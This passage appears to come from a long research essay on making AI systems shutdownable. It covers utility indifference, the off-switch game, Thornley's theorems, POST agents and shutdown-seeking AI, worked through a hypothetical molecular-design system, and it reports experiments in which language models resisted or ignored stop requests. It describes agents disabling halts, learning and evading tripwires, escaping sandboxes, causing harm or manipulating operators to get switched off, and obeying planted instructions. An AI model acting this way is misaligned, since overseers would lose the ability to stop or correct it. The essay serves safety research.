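An obvious fix is to penalise the system for interfering with the halt. Soares and colleagues rejected this because the agent would still have a reason to interfere and would look for methods the penalty's wording didn't cover. They compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element that competes with the heating coil, when the sensible fix is to redesign the coil.

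### Compensating the system

A laboratory could instead award the designer points for halting. The table gives the designer's expected score for different awards. "Sets off the alarm" means the designer makes the halt certain, for which it also loses 1 point.

| Total score after a halt | Leaves the halt alone | Disables the halt | Sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92 | 99 | 19 |
| 95 | 99.5 | 99 | 94 |
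| 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 120 | 102 | 99 | 119 |

The designer will not interfere with a halt only if the halt is worth between 90 and about 101 points. This safe range narrows as interfering loses the designer fewer points. If the loss is 0.1 points, the range is only 99 to about 100.1. Soares and colleagues proved the general result that an agent will accept a loss to prevent a shutdown if the award for it is too low, or to cause one if the award is too high. They considered the second case potentially very dangerous, since an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make its operators press it. Some researchers would deliberately use such a preference by making shutdown the system's goal.

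A fixed award soon becomes wrong because the value of finishing changes. Suppose the laboratory sets the award at 100, and a new order raises the value of finishing to 150. The designer then gets 149 by disabling the halt and 145 by leaving it alone. If the project instead goes badly and finishing is worth only 50, the designer gets 99 by setting off the alarm and 55 by leaving it alone.

Utility indifference solves this by recalculating the award. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose operators keep a finger on a detonator in case it turns against them. The detonator alone gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives or of the person holding the button. Armstrong's idea was to make the AI indifferent instead. In the 2015 version, an agent takes an action a, its operators then press the button or don't, and the agent acts once more. Let N be its score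 for ordinary work and S its score for shutting down properly. If the operators press the button, the agent receives S plus a compensation term:

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

Here E is the expected value, given the action and whether the button was pressed. The first term gives the agent the value it would have expected without the press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second term subtracts the value it expects from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press.

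If nothing stops the designer, N, the value of finishing, is 100. If a clean shutdown scores 5, the compensation is 95, so a halt is also worth 100 in total. When the value of finishing rises to 150, the compensation automatically rises to 145. In either case, the designer would lose a point by disabling the halt and gain nothing. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when it sees that the button is down, and that it will not give up any value, however small, to change the probability of a press.

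The same proof implies the first failure, which is that the agent also won't give up any points to keep its shutdown working. Suppose the designer writes a helper program to run simulations, and making the helper obey the halt would lower the designer's score by 0.01 points. Without that feature, a halt leaves the helper running, and S falls from 5 to −995. But the compensation rises by the same thousand points, so the designer still expects 100, compared with 99.99 if it includes the feature. It therefore leaves the feature out, and when the tripwire later stops the designer, the helper keeps running.

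The second failure is that the agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues illustrated this with a coin toss that gives an agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 5 points. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads. Because the agent considers only cases where the button stays up, it calculates an expected score of 10 and builds the arm. By the same reasoning, an AI doing design work that had to run a risky simulation would arrange for its own alarm to go off if the simulation failed.

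Soares and colleagues thought a different theory of how the agent reasons about its choices might fix the coin problem. They considered the helper problem harder because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They also pointed out that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent that has, for instance, started putting up a building with heavy machinery. It is easier to define for a limited AI. The designer only outputs lists of atoms, so saving its state and cutting the power is close to a complete definition, as long as there are no helpers.

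### Uncertainty about the goal

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tries to give the agent a reason to value being halted. In the game, a person can switch off a robot, and the robot can disable the switch. The robot doesn't know how good its plan is, and it treats the person's decision as evidence of the plan's quality.

Suppose the robot gives its plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 points and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Disabling its off-switch and going ahead has an expected value of −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. Leaving the off-switch alone has an expected value of 6 if the person always stops a bad plan and lets a good one go ahead. The robot therefore keeps its off-switch, because the person knows better than it does whether the plan is good.

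The result depends on how sure the robot is and how reliable the person is. If the robot is 98% sure that its plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.4, while leaving the decision to a perfect judge is worth 9.8. If the person judges wrongly 5% of the time, leaving the decision to them is worth only 9.29, so the robot disables the switch. A robot with no doubt about its objective has a reason to disable the switch unless the person is perfectly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, because the original's assumptions about both are typically unrealistic. Sven Neth's *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025) also criticizes the approach.

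Soares and colleagues had already raised a related difficulty by imagining an agent that is told to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. This agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because its uncertainty about what produces satisfaction doesn't extend to whether the programmers were mistaken in choosing satisfaction as the goal.

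The approach has a more basic problem for the molecular designer. It works only if the system treats a person's decision as information about what it should do, and to do that it needs a model of the person. A laboratory that adopted the approach would have to teach the designer about people, which domain restriction is meant to prevent.

### Thornley's three theorems

The results so far concern agents that maximise an expected score, but Thornley proved three theorems about a wider class of agents. In his basic setting, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Each choice affects only the probability of a press.

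According to the First Theorem, an agent that prefers what happens when the button stays up will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers what happens after a press will reliably try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- It predicts at least one step ahead and uses the prediction to choose.
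- It doesn't care whether it tried to manipulate the button, only about everything else that happens.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it is also indifferent to shifting probability from one to the other.
- If it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

An agent could still avoid the problem by having no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows that this is rare. The theorem keeps the first and fifth conditions and adds completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's example is an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run. For runs of equal length, it prefers more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run. The agent can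 lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs, because if 3 facts in a short run are exactly as good as 2 in a long one, then 3 in a long run must be better than both. In at least 30 pairs, therefore, it has a reason to influence the button.

Interfering with the shutdown button usually takes time and resources, which might deter the agent. By the Third Theorem, this deterrent fails in some cases for any agent that is even slightly patient, that is, one that sometimes gives up a little now for more later. Suppose an agent prefers scores of 9 today and 12 tomorrow to 10 on both days, and prefers 10 on both days to 10 today followed by a shutdown. It then also prefers 9 and 12 to 10 and a shutdown, so it will give up a point today to still be running tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more, but developers can't simply remove patience because it also makes agents useful.

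Thornley offers the theorems as a guide for designers, since an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must break at least one of the conditions. Most of the conditions are hard to give up. For example, an agent that doesn't think one step ahead is not much use. Training the agent to dislike manipulating the button would break the third condition, but Thornley doubts anyone could confirm that the dislike was strong and general enough.

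Thorstad thinks this condition is less secure than it looks. His dog would like to eat whatever it finds in the street, but drops it when told to. Thornley's basic setting includes no such command. If people first ask an agent to shut down, the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about human preferences will also see a difference between obeying and disobeying. Either effect could make it accept the shutdown. Thorstad argues that the theorems imply a serious risk only if we assume the agent is badly confused about what people want or largely indifferent to it.

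But a limited AI comes close to fitting that assumption by design. It can't treat a shutdown request as a warning if it has no model of the people making the request. A tripwire also halts the system directly, so there may be no request to learn from.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a condition called "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life, from start to shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

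Thornley says an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. In Thornley's ice cream example, someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. These choices aren't odd, but no set of numerical scores can represent them.

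With some further conditions, POST implies that the agent maximises its expected score while ignoring how likely each length of life is. Suppose the tripwire would halt the designer on day 60 with a score of 20, and the designer would otherwise finish on day 90 with a score of 100. Disabling the halt lowers the score by 1 point and works 999 times in 1,000, so both lengths remain possible. The designer would then score 19 in the short life and 99 in the long one, instead of 20 and 100. Because disabling the halt is worse at both lengths and the designer ignores the change in their probabilities, it leaves the halt alone. Its preferences about pumps don't affect the result. Thornley makes the same point with an agent that only wants paperclips.

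This argument works only if disabling the halt would lower the designer's score. If it had no effect on the score, the designer would have no reason to avoid it. If the monitoring program took up memory that the designer could use for better simulations, removing it would raise the score at both lengths, so the designer would have a reason to remove it. Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, behind training agents to do what people want and training them not to resist shutdown. He doesn't claim that it makes an agent repair its safety equipment.

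To train a POST agent, developers give it lower rewards for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length and keep it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. Its best strategy is then to choose the length at random. Thornley reports that the method worked well on simple reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested it further in 2026, in an experiment that Thorstad describes. Their agents move around a small grid collecting coins, and they can make a run longer by stepping on a button. The team used two measures:

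neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

usefulness = Σ P(l) × (coins collected in runs of length l ÷ most coins possible in that length)

P(l) is the probability that a run has length l, and the coin counts are expected values. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if both are equally likely and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

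Thorstad objects to the second measure, usefulness. Suppose a short run offers at most 1 coin and a long run offers 9. An ordinary agent extends the run and collects 9. A neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages 5, yet both agents have a usefulness of 1. The loss has no upper limit, because the neutral agent would still choose at random if the long run offered a million coins. Thorstad calls this a high "safety tax", meaning performance given up for safety, and thinks developers should find out how much agents resist shutdown before accepting it. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their sense of usefulness differs from the everyday one.

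The loss in performance should be smaller for a pivotal task. A general assistant may often do better by keeping itself running, but the laboratory decides how long the molecular designer runs, and designing a good pump rarely depends on that choice. It is less certain whether a property trained into agents on small grids would last in a system capable of superhuman chemistry. Critics have argued that an agent without complete preferences can be led through a series of trades until it pays for something it could have had for free, and might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan at the start and stick to it.

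### Wanting the halt, or never thinking about it

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states more broadly that an AI's design should never bring it into conflict with its operators. A tripwire's halt, like a shutdown button, can meet this rule if the AI either wants the halt to work as intended or never thinks about it.

With the first way, each fix tends to leave a new problem. If developers make the AI want a shutdown button to exist, it still wants the button not to be used. If they make it want the button pressed whenever its operators want that, it has a reason to influence what they want. If they make it want to shut down after a press, it may build a second agent to complete its task. Utility indifference and POST are both attempts to prevent these failures with a general rule instead of a special clause for each.

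The second way is more natural for a limited AI. Its developers already keep it from reasoning about whole subjects, and they can include the halt among these, for example by leaving it off a list of approved topics. The designer then doesn't need to give the AI special preferences about the halt, because the AI never makes the calculation that favoured disabling it.

Arbital warns that this ignorance may not last, because the best explanation of the world includes the shutdown button. A system that searches widely for good explanations will tend to represent the button, and nobody knows a general way to prevent this by dividing the world into subjects. The molecular designer, for example, might detect that a few of its simulations ended without a result. If it is trained to predict how long simulations take, predicting these interruptions makes it more accurate. The interruptions come after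 certain patterns in its own activity, because the monitoring program reacts to those patterns. A variable for "something that stops the run after activity of this kind" would therefore improve its predictions. That variable is a crude model of the tripwire, and each false alarm gives the designer another example from which to learn it.

So the second way works for a while, and the tripwire has to go off within that time. This is another reason to set the threshold at reasoning about people instead of waiting for the system to form plans, since a system with only a rough model of its customers may not yet have discovered that it can be halted.

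Developers might want to train the system to accept halts, in case it does find out. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a formal reason to worry about a system that first faces shutdown after training. It considers every reward function that would have produced the right behaviour in training. For each one that makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, swapping two of its values gives another that makes shutdown a worse choice, provided that the agent gives enough weight to future reward. If all these functions are equally likely, the agent will shut down at most half the time, and the more states it could stay in instead, the less often it will shut down.

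Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely, because neural networks carry over what they learn to similar cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. That reply works for a language model, which is trained on text about orders, refusals and off-switches, but the designer has no similar cases to learn from. Thorstad accepts that practice with shutdown requests during training could help, but it would also show the designer that it can be stopped, and the second way works only if the designer lacks that information.

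### What language models do when told to stop

In the best-known experiment on shutdown resistance, first reported by Palisade Research in 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, a message said that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, kept themselves running and went on to further problems in 88–95% of trials. When the user told the models to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

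Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* repeated the experiment in a similar setting, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team counted a model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately, so even a short look around before accepting the shutdown counted as a failure. With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 trials. When told that it must allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%. When the instructions said clearly that the shutdown took priority over the math problems and explained what to do, it complied in all 1,000 trials. It still did so when the message added that the operators would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 trials each. All three models also complied every time when they were told to shut down after finishing the problems.

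The team concluded that the models had resisted because they had two conflicting instructions and couldn't tell which took priority. It considered this a simpler explanation than a drive to survive, though it did not rule out a mild preference for staying on. Gemini may also not have taken the shutdown seriously. Among the trials where it failed to comply, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of those without a warning and 89% of those with one.

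In the discussion below the post, one commenter argued that the team had missed the interesting part of the result, which was that the models had recognised that a shutdown would stop them from finishing and had acted on it, as instrumental convergence predicts. Instructions can block the cases people think of, but probably not all the others. A member of the team replied that the results fit a narrow version of instrumental convergence, in which a model protects the task it has just been given, but gave no evidence that training had produced a general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter saw no real difference between the two, since a general tendency would consist of the same reasoning applied to more tasks.

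Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete the task. That is enough for the argument about tripwires, since the designer in the first calculation disabled its halt to finish a project, not because it feared death. The experiments don't show how far the behaviour extends. Thorstad points out that Palisade tested a single task in which nobody could come to harm, and that most of the thirteen models show little sign of widespread resistance once the instructions are clear.

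*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) covered many more situations. The team, which includes Thornley, took records of AI agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and recorded the model's next response. It tested seven models on two sets of computing tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on recorded conversations with software developers. It tried six wordings of the request at ten positions in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. They failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the developer conversations.

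The team also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which it hid a stop request in a file or search result that the model read while working. A model should ignore such a request because anyone could have put it there.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check: failed to stop (%) | SWE-bench, no check (%) | Terminal-Bench, with check (%) | Terminal-Bench, no check (%) | Hidden requests obeyed (of 32) |
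|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable caution about who is giving the order. Qwen and Fable 5 often ignored real requests that they couldn't check, but they almost never obeyed a planted one. Gemini stopped for nearly anyone who asked. But caution doesn't explain every failure. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine.

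When models gave a reason, they often cited the task. In 25.8% of failures in the developer conversations, the model wrote that its work came first, and in 14.4% of failures on SWE-bench it wrote that it had nearly finished. Kimi responded to a warning about its computing budget by hurrying to apply a fix "before running out of budget". These statements don't establish what caused the behaviour, and in about half the failures on SWE-bench the model gave no explanation.

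The experiments show that current models sometimes put an unfinished task ahead of an order to stop, and Google DeepMind's results suggest that clear instructions can largely prevent this. A system trained only on molecules couldn't read those instructions, and if a laboratory found a way to convey them, it would also be telling the system about the halt. The experiments don't measure how often a tripwire would fail. Biyani and colleagues tested whether a model stops working when a message asks it to, whereas the molecular designer's tripwire cuts the power whether or not the system agrees. On the two benchmarks, they didn't carry out the commands that the models gave after being asked to stop.

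## Giving the system the goal of shutting itself down

When the laboratory offered the molecular designer too many points for a halt, the designer preferred to set off its own alarm. Soares and colleagues counted that preference as a failure, but researchers who propose shutdown-seeking AI want to produce it. They would give the AI shutdown as its final or primary goal and block its access to its off-switch. It would then work for people because that is its only way to be shut down. The goal also acts as a tripwire, because an AI that gained an ability to get past the block would switch itself off.

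### Rewards below zero

The idea has a mathematical precursor. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns from rewards and considers every environment a computer program could generate. No computer could run AIXI, but its definition is exact enough to prove theorems about it.

At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The probabilities that AIXI gives to all the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. This began as a technicality, because some programs run for ever without producing another output and no general method can identify them all. Martin and colleagues interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. For an action a after a history h,

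chance of death = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

where ν is the agent's model of the environment and the sum covers every possible percept e. A dead agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions.

They proved that a reward-maximising agent values this kind of death exactly as it would value a permanent state with a reward of zero. Suppose one action kills the agent and another earns it 0.3 points a step for ten steps. The totals are 0 and 3, so the agent stays alive. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, the totals become 0 and −7, and the agent chooses death. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't affect the choice, because every option loses equally, but here it does because the value of death stays at zero.

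The two main theorems cover an agent that already knows how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once, as long as some other action has a value above zero. If all its rewards are negative, it takes an action that is certain to kill it at once whenever one is available.

An agent that learns about its environment can never observe its own death, so it can come to underestimate the risk of dying. Suppose every step carries a 10% risk of death, and the agent initially considers this environment and an otherwise identical safe one equally likely. Each step it survives multiplies the odds that it is in the dangerous environment by 0.9, and after 50 steps they are about 1 to 194. Similarly, a shutdown-seeking agent that had survived many attempts to use an unreliable off-switch might conclude that the switch didn't work. It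 would still be interested in a switch it had never tried, because surviving makes it more confident only about the actions it has taken.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using negative rewards as a tripwire. Other tripwires need an explicit condition, which a clever system might subvert. An agent that seeks death because its rewards are negative would destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. They added that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to shut down would be a considerable design problem.

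### An obstacle that only a dangerous ability can remove

Goldstein and Pamela Robinson worked on that design problem. Their AI's only final goal is to shut itself down, and it operates in what they call an unfriendly environment, which ideally prevents it from doing so until it develops a dangerous ability. They give an example for each of several such abilities.

If developers worry about the AI hacking, they can put the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offer the AI access to the safe in exchange for completing tasks. The AI does the tasks unless it learns to break the lock, in which case it opens the safe and presses the button. If developers worry about the AI getting Internet access, they can publish the shutdown procedure on a website. If a robot must stay in one room, they can put its button in the room next door.

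In the last example, the developers give the AI the goal of shutting down but also command it not to, so it can shut down only if it learns to disobey. This is the least convincing of the four examples because it assumes that an obedient AI is unable to disobey. A language model that follows an order usually has the ability to ignore it, as the experiments on shutdown resistance showed. A shutdown would therefore show only that the AI's motive to shut down had become stronger than its motive to obey, which could happen without any new ability. Goldstein and Robinson also acknowledge that this version gives the AI a reason to manipulate people into withdrawing the command.

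### Specifying the goal and finishing it

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to specify than most goals. Nobody knows how to define human flourishing for a machine, but developers could define shutdown as computing use below a certain threshold. They could train the AI in an environment with a button and give it a large reward for each press. The same goal would work for any task, since developers would only need to change what the AI must do to get access to the button.

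Rewarding an AI for shutting itself down could still give it the wrong goal. In one earlier experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack one Lego block on another, so they rewarded it according to the height of the bottom of the block. The system flipped the block over instead. Similarly, an AI rewarded for pressing a shutdown button might come to value pressing the button rather than shutting down. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that Martin and colleagues' negative rewards might help, because an agent that loses points for every moment it runs gains nothing by disconnecting the button.

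Their second argument is about what they call entrenchment. Suppose an AI's goal is to have at least a thousand paperclips, and it has made a million. It may be 99.999% confident of success, but it can still raise that figure by counting again, making more paperclips or guarding the ones it has. If it maximises its expected score and never treats anything as certain, it will always have a reason to continue, and it may eventually compete with people for resources.

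Shutdown is different because an AI that has succeeded can't do anything more. It also can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, since any belief would show that it was still running, a point for which Goldstein and Robinson cite Descartes. Any entrenchment would therefore have to happen before the AI pressed the button.

Commenters on a related proposal by Eric Zhang described a remaining problem: an AI that wants to stay off for ever may want to prevent anyone from restarting it. Suppose that if it presses the button now, there is a 90% chance that nobody will restart it. Taking control of the laboratory first would raise this to 100%, but if it tried and failed, the laboratory would remove its shutdown goal and keep it running. Trying to take control is then the better choice only if it has more than a 90% chance of succeeding. Goldstein and Robinson make the same argument without numbers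 and conclude that a simple attempt at shutdown is more reliable. They are right about a system that would probably fail to take control, but their reply doesn't cover one that would almost certainly succeed.

A goal of temporary shutdown may be worse, because the AI would have a reason to protect itself while it was off. The safest goal would probably concern only the current run, leaving the AI indifferent to whether the laboratory starts another. It is uncertain whether training could produce a goal with exactly that limit.

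### Two sandboxes and a button

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) developed the environment further. In its design, the AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The outer sandbox is as hard and slow to escape as its builders can make it. The inner one is deliberately weaker, so that an AI with any ability approaching a dangerous level can escape it. Between the two is a simple, fast and reliable shutdown button.

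The AI's primary goal is to shut itself down quickly and gracefully by pressing a button. If it can't, its secondary goal is to help people through a narrow channel such as text messages. Developers could instead leave out the secondary goal and promise to shut the AI down once it has done a reasonable job. In either version, they tell the AI that the button exists and that breaking out of the outer sandbox is not acceptable.

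Each dangerous ability should give the AI its own way to reach the shutdown button. For example, developers could set up a public web page and open the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted Internet access could then reach the button with a single visit, and so could one that persuaded a person to visit the page. If developers worry that the AI will manipulate people, they can also include puzzles about what people believe. Solving these should be easier than manipulating someone.

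Conitzer suggests giving the AI the goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down. An AI whose goal is only to press the button might find a way to press it that leaves the AI running, and one whose goal is only to shut down might do so by blowing up the world. The button must work, because an AI that is still running after pressing it might gather resources to press it again.

### Four assumptions and a short proof

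Conitzer also sets out conditions under which the design would keep people from ever building a dangerous AI. He describes each AI by a list of its abilities. For every dangerous list c, he assumes that there is a lower list a, with a smaller value for every ability, such that:

- (a) Any AI with at least the abilities in a can escape the inner sandbox.
- (b) Developers will at some point test an AI whose abilities, b, lie between a and c, and finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful.
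- (c) That AI will immediately escape the inner sandbox and press the button.
- (d) The developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

Suppose an AI that scores 7 out of 10 for hacking and 8 out of 10 for predicting people is dangerous. Leaving the inner sandbox might require scores of 4 and 5, and the developers might test an AI with scores of 5 and 6. If they had ever built the dangerous AI, they would have tested the weaker one first. The weaker AI could have left the inner sandbox, by (a), and would have done so and pressed the button, by (c). The developers would then have stopped, by (d), so they could not have built the dangerous AI, which contradicts the assumption that they did.

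The proof is easy because the assumptions rule out nearly all the difficulties. An AI that scored 2 for hacking and 9 for predicting people couldn't use the exit in the example, but it might be just as dangerous. It would need another exit that required almost no hacking, and developers who hadn't foreseen such an AI wouldn't have built one. Assumption (b) rules out sudden jumps in ability, (c) requires the AI to have the intended goal, and (d) requires developers to stop instead of making the exit harder.

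Conitzer presents the theorem as a way of finding out what could go wrong. He also considers a weaker claim, that adding a shutdown goal to other safety measures never makes things worse. Even this claim has no general proof, because an AI that escaped people's control might turn out to be good for them. He therefore assumes that people would want to shut down any AI whose abilities made them uncomfortable.

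### A puzzle about what a customer believes

The molecular designer should shut down when it starts to reason about people, so the laboratory could let it shut down by solving a puzzle that requires such reasoning. The puzzle can't use English, but the laboratory could write it in the terms of an order. Each problem would give the voltage at which a pump actually ran and a false reading that the customer received. In half the problems, the customer would later receive a correction. The designer would have to predict whether the customer's next order would be for a high-voltage or a low-voltage pump.

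A designer that considered only the pump would use the true voltage, and it would be wrong whenever the customer still relied on the false reading. To get every answer right, it would have to keep track of what the customer had been told. Its chance of guessing all twenty answers correctly would be about one in a million. Getting them all right would give it access to the button.

Unlike a probe, the puzzle doesn't need verified examples of strategic awareness, because the signal is whether the designer solves it. It could still cause a false alarm if the designer learned the rule "use the last reading the customer received" without forming a real model of a person.

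The puzzle also gives the designer information about customers, which domain restriction was supposed to prevent. Zhang (2023) describes this difficulty in *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a post named after a cartoon character that exists only to finish a task and vanish. Zhang proposes "tripwire problems" for an AI that is supposed to think about one domain. Some lie slightly outside the domain, and others are visible only to an AI that understands its situation. Zhang notes that these problems may encourage the thinking they are meant to detect. The second kind partly avoids this, since an unaware AI wouldn't see the problem, but Zhang expects it may be harder to avoid with the first kind.

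Goldstein and Robinson doubt that a shutdown-seeking AI would be more motivated than other AIs to develop dangerous abilities, because such abilities are useful for almost any goal. Their argument is more convincing for a general assistant than for the designer. Because each order is scored separately and handled by a fresh copy, the designer would otherwise gain little from understanding its customers, and the puzzle would give it a strong new reason to try to understand them.

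The laboratory could at least avoid explaining to the designer what the halt is. Martin and colleagues point out that an agent can act effectively with regard to its own death without explicitly representing it. The designer would only have to learn that a certain output stops the loss of points. However, the laboratory would still lose the protection of having a designer that never considers the halt at all.

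### When the designer works and when it tries the puzzle

Suppose the designer loses 1 point for every hour it runs, and the laboratory will switch it off when it delivers a pump, which takes 100 hours. An attempt at the puzzle takes 2 hours and works with probability p. If the designer makes one attempt and then returns to the pump if necessary, its expected running time is

2 + (1 − p) × 100 hours

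This is less than 100 hours if p is above 2%. Whether the designer then wastes its time depends on what it learns from failure.

| Chance that an attempt works | What the designer does | Expected hours until shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Designs the pump | 100 |
| 95% | Tries the puzzle, almost certainly shuts down | 7 |
| 9% at first, 1% after one failure | Tries once, then designs the pump | 93 |
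| 3% every time | Keeps trying the puzzle | 67 |

The laboratory wants the outcomes in the first two rows. In the third row, the designer thinks there is a 10% chance that it can solve puzzles of this kind, and that if it can, each attempt has a 90% chance of working. One failure is strong evidence that it can't, so it gives up after 2 hours. In the last row, the designer learns nothing from failure, so it faces the same choice after every attempt and never designs a pump. This might happen with a code that it could only guess.

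Conitzer recommends puzzles that an AI will either solve immediately or never solve, and he thinks developers could make giving up after a short while clearly the best choice. He concedes that today's language models might spend all their time looking for a way out.

A secondary objective can give the designer a reason to delay its shutdown. Suppose it can certainly solve the puzzle but also earns points for finishing a pump. It loses 2 points if it shuts down now and 100 if it finishes the pump first. If the pump is worth more than 98 points, it will finish the pump first, and the laboratory will have a strategically aware designer running for four extra days. The points for a pump therefore have to stay below 98, even when an order is unusually valuable.

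### Getting switched off by doing harm

In the same example, the designer could get itself switched off by causing harm, as Soares and colleagues feared. It could spend 5 hours designing a pump that releases a poison and submit it openly. If this gives it a 50% chance of being switched off at once, and otherwise it has to start the real pump, its expected running time is 5 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 hours. Honest work would take 100 hours, so the harmful design serves its goal better.

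Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers can change the environment so that misbehaving no longer helps the AI reach its goal. They suggest a slow shutdown, in which the laboratory cuts the AI's computing power until it can barely act but doesn't switch it off. If the designer had to spend 1,000 hours in that state after delivering a poisonous pump, its expected running time would rise to 555 hours, so it would do the honest work instead. They think developers can use such failures to improve the next version. Their example is an AI that produces disturbing pictures instead of cute animals, which people can easily survive. The reply is weaker if the first misbehaviour could cause serious harm.

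A slow shutdown also works poorly with an external tripwire. If an alarm halts the designer at once, the designer has a reason to set it off deliberately, whereas an alarm that starts a slow shutdown gives the designer a reason to hide whatever would trigger it. Deliberate alarms are the less serious problem, because a system that can fake an alarm must know something about its monitor, and the laboratory would want to halt such a system anyway.

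In the discussion of Zhang's post, a commenter asked whether the AI might bully its operators into shutting it down. The reply was that it could do so only if it understood its situation, which the tripwire is meant to detect. Conitzer also relies on the safeguard working before the AI can manipulate people, since he asks for puzzles that are easier than manipulation. But nobody has measured whether an AI that can manipulate people could always solve such a puzzle first. If it couldn't, the goal of shutting itself down would give it a motive for harm that an ordinary chemistry system wouldn't have.

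### Copies and helpers

An AI that seeks its own shutdown also needs some idea of what counts as itself. Goldstein and Robinson mention that an AI that identifies with all its copies and similar versions might try to destroy the world to make sure they were all off. At the other extreme, an AI might regard every small change to itself as its end, and would then have no shutdown left to seek.

Conitzer describes a subtler case, in which the AI cares only about its own shutdown but believes that similar AIs reason as it does. Under some theories of rational choice, it should help them shut down, because helping them is evidence that they will help it. It might then act in the world before pressing its own button. Conitzer suggests that the goal could exclude help from other AIs.

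An AI might also build another system to get itself switched off, or to complete the task that earns its shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson expect the AI to make this helper safe, and probably shutdown-seeking as well, because it would face the same risks as human developers who create an AI. This argument applies only to dangers that arise while the first AI is still running. That AI has no reason to prevent the helper from becoming dangerous a week after the shutdown, because it will already have reached its goal.

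Ordinary restrictions could keep the molecular designer from most of these actions, since it has no network access and no permission to start other programs. A laboratory can also delete the copies it doesn't need. Those restrictions would have to work before the designer found the button, so the shutdown goal again supplements domain restriction rather than replacing it.

### A different goal from the one intended

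All the arguments so far assume that the AI has the goal its developers chose. But it may have pressed the shutdown button thousands of times in training, which might instead teach it to maximise the number of times it shuts down. It would then want somebody to restart it so that it could shut down again. Or it might learn to press the button only in the simulated rooms where pressing earned a reward.

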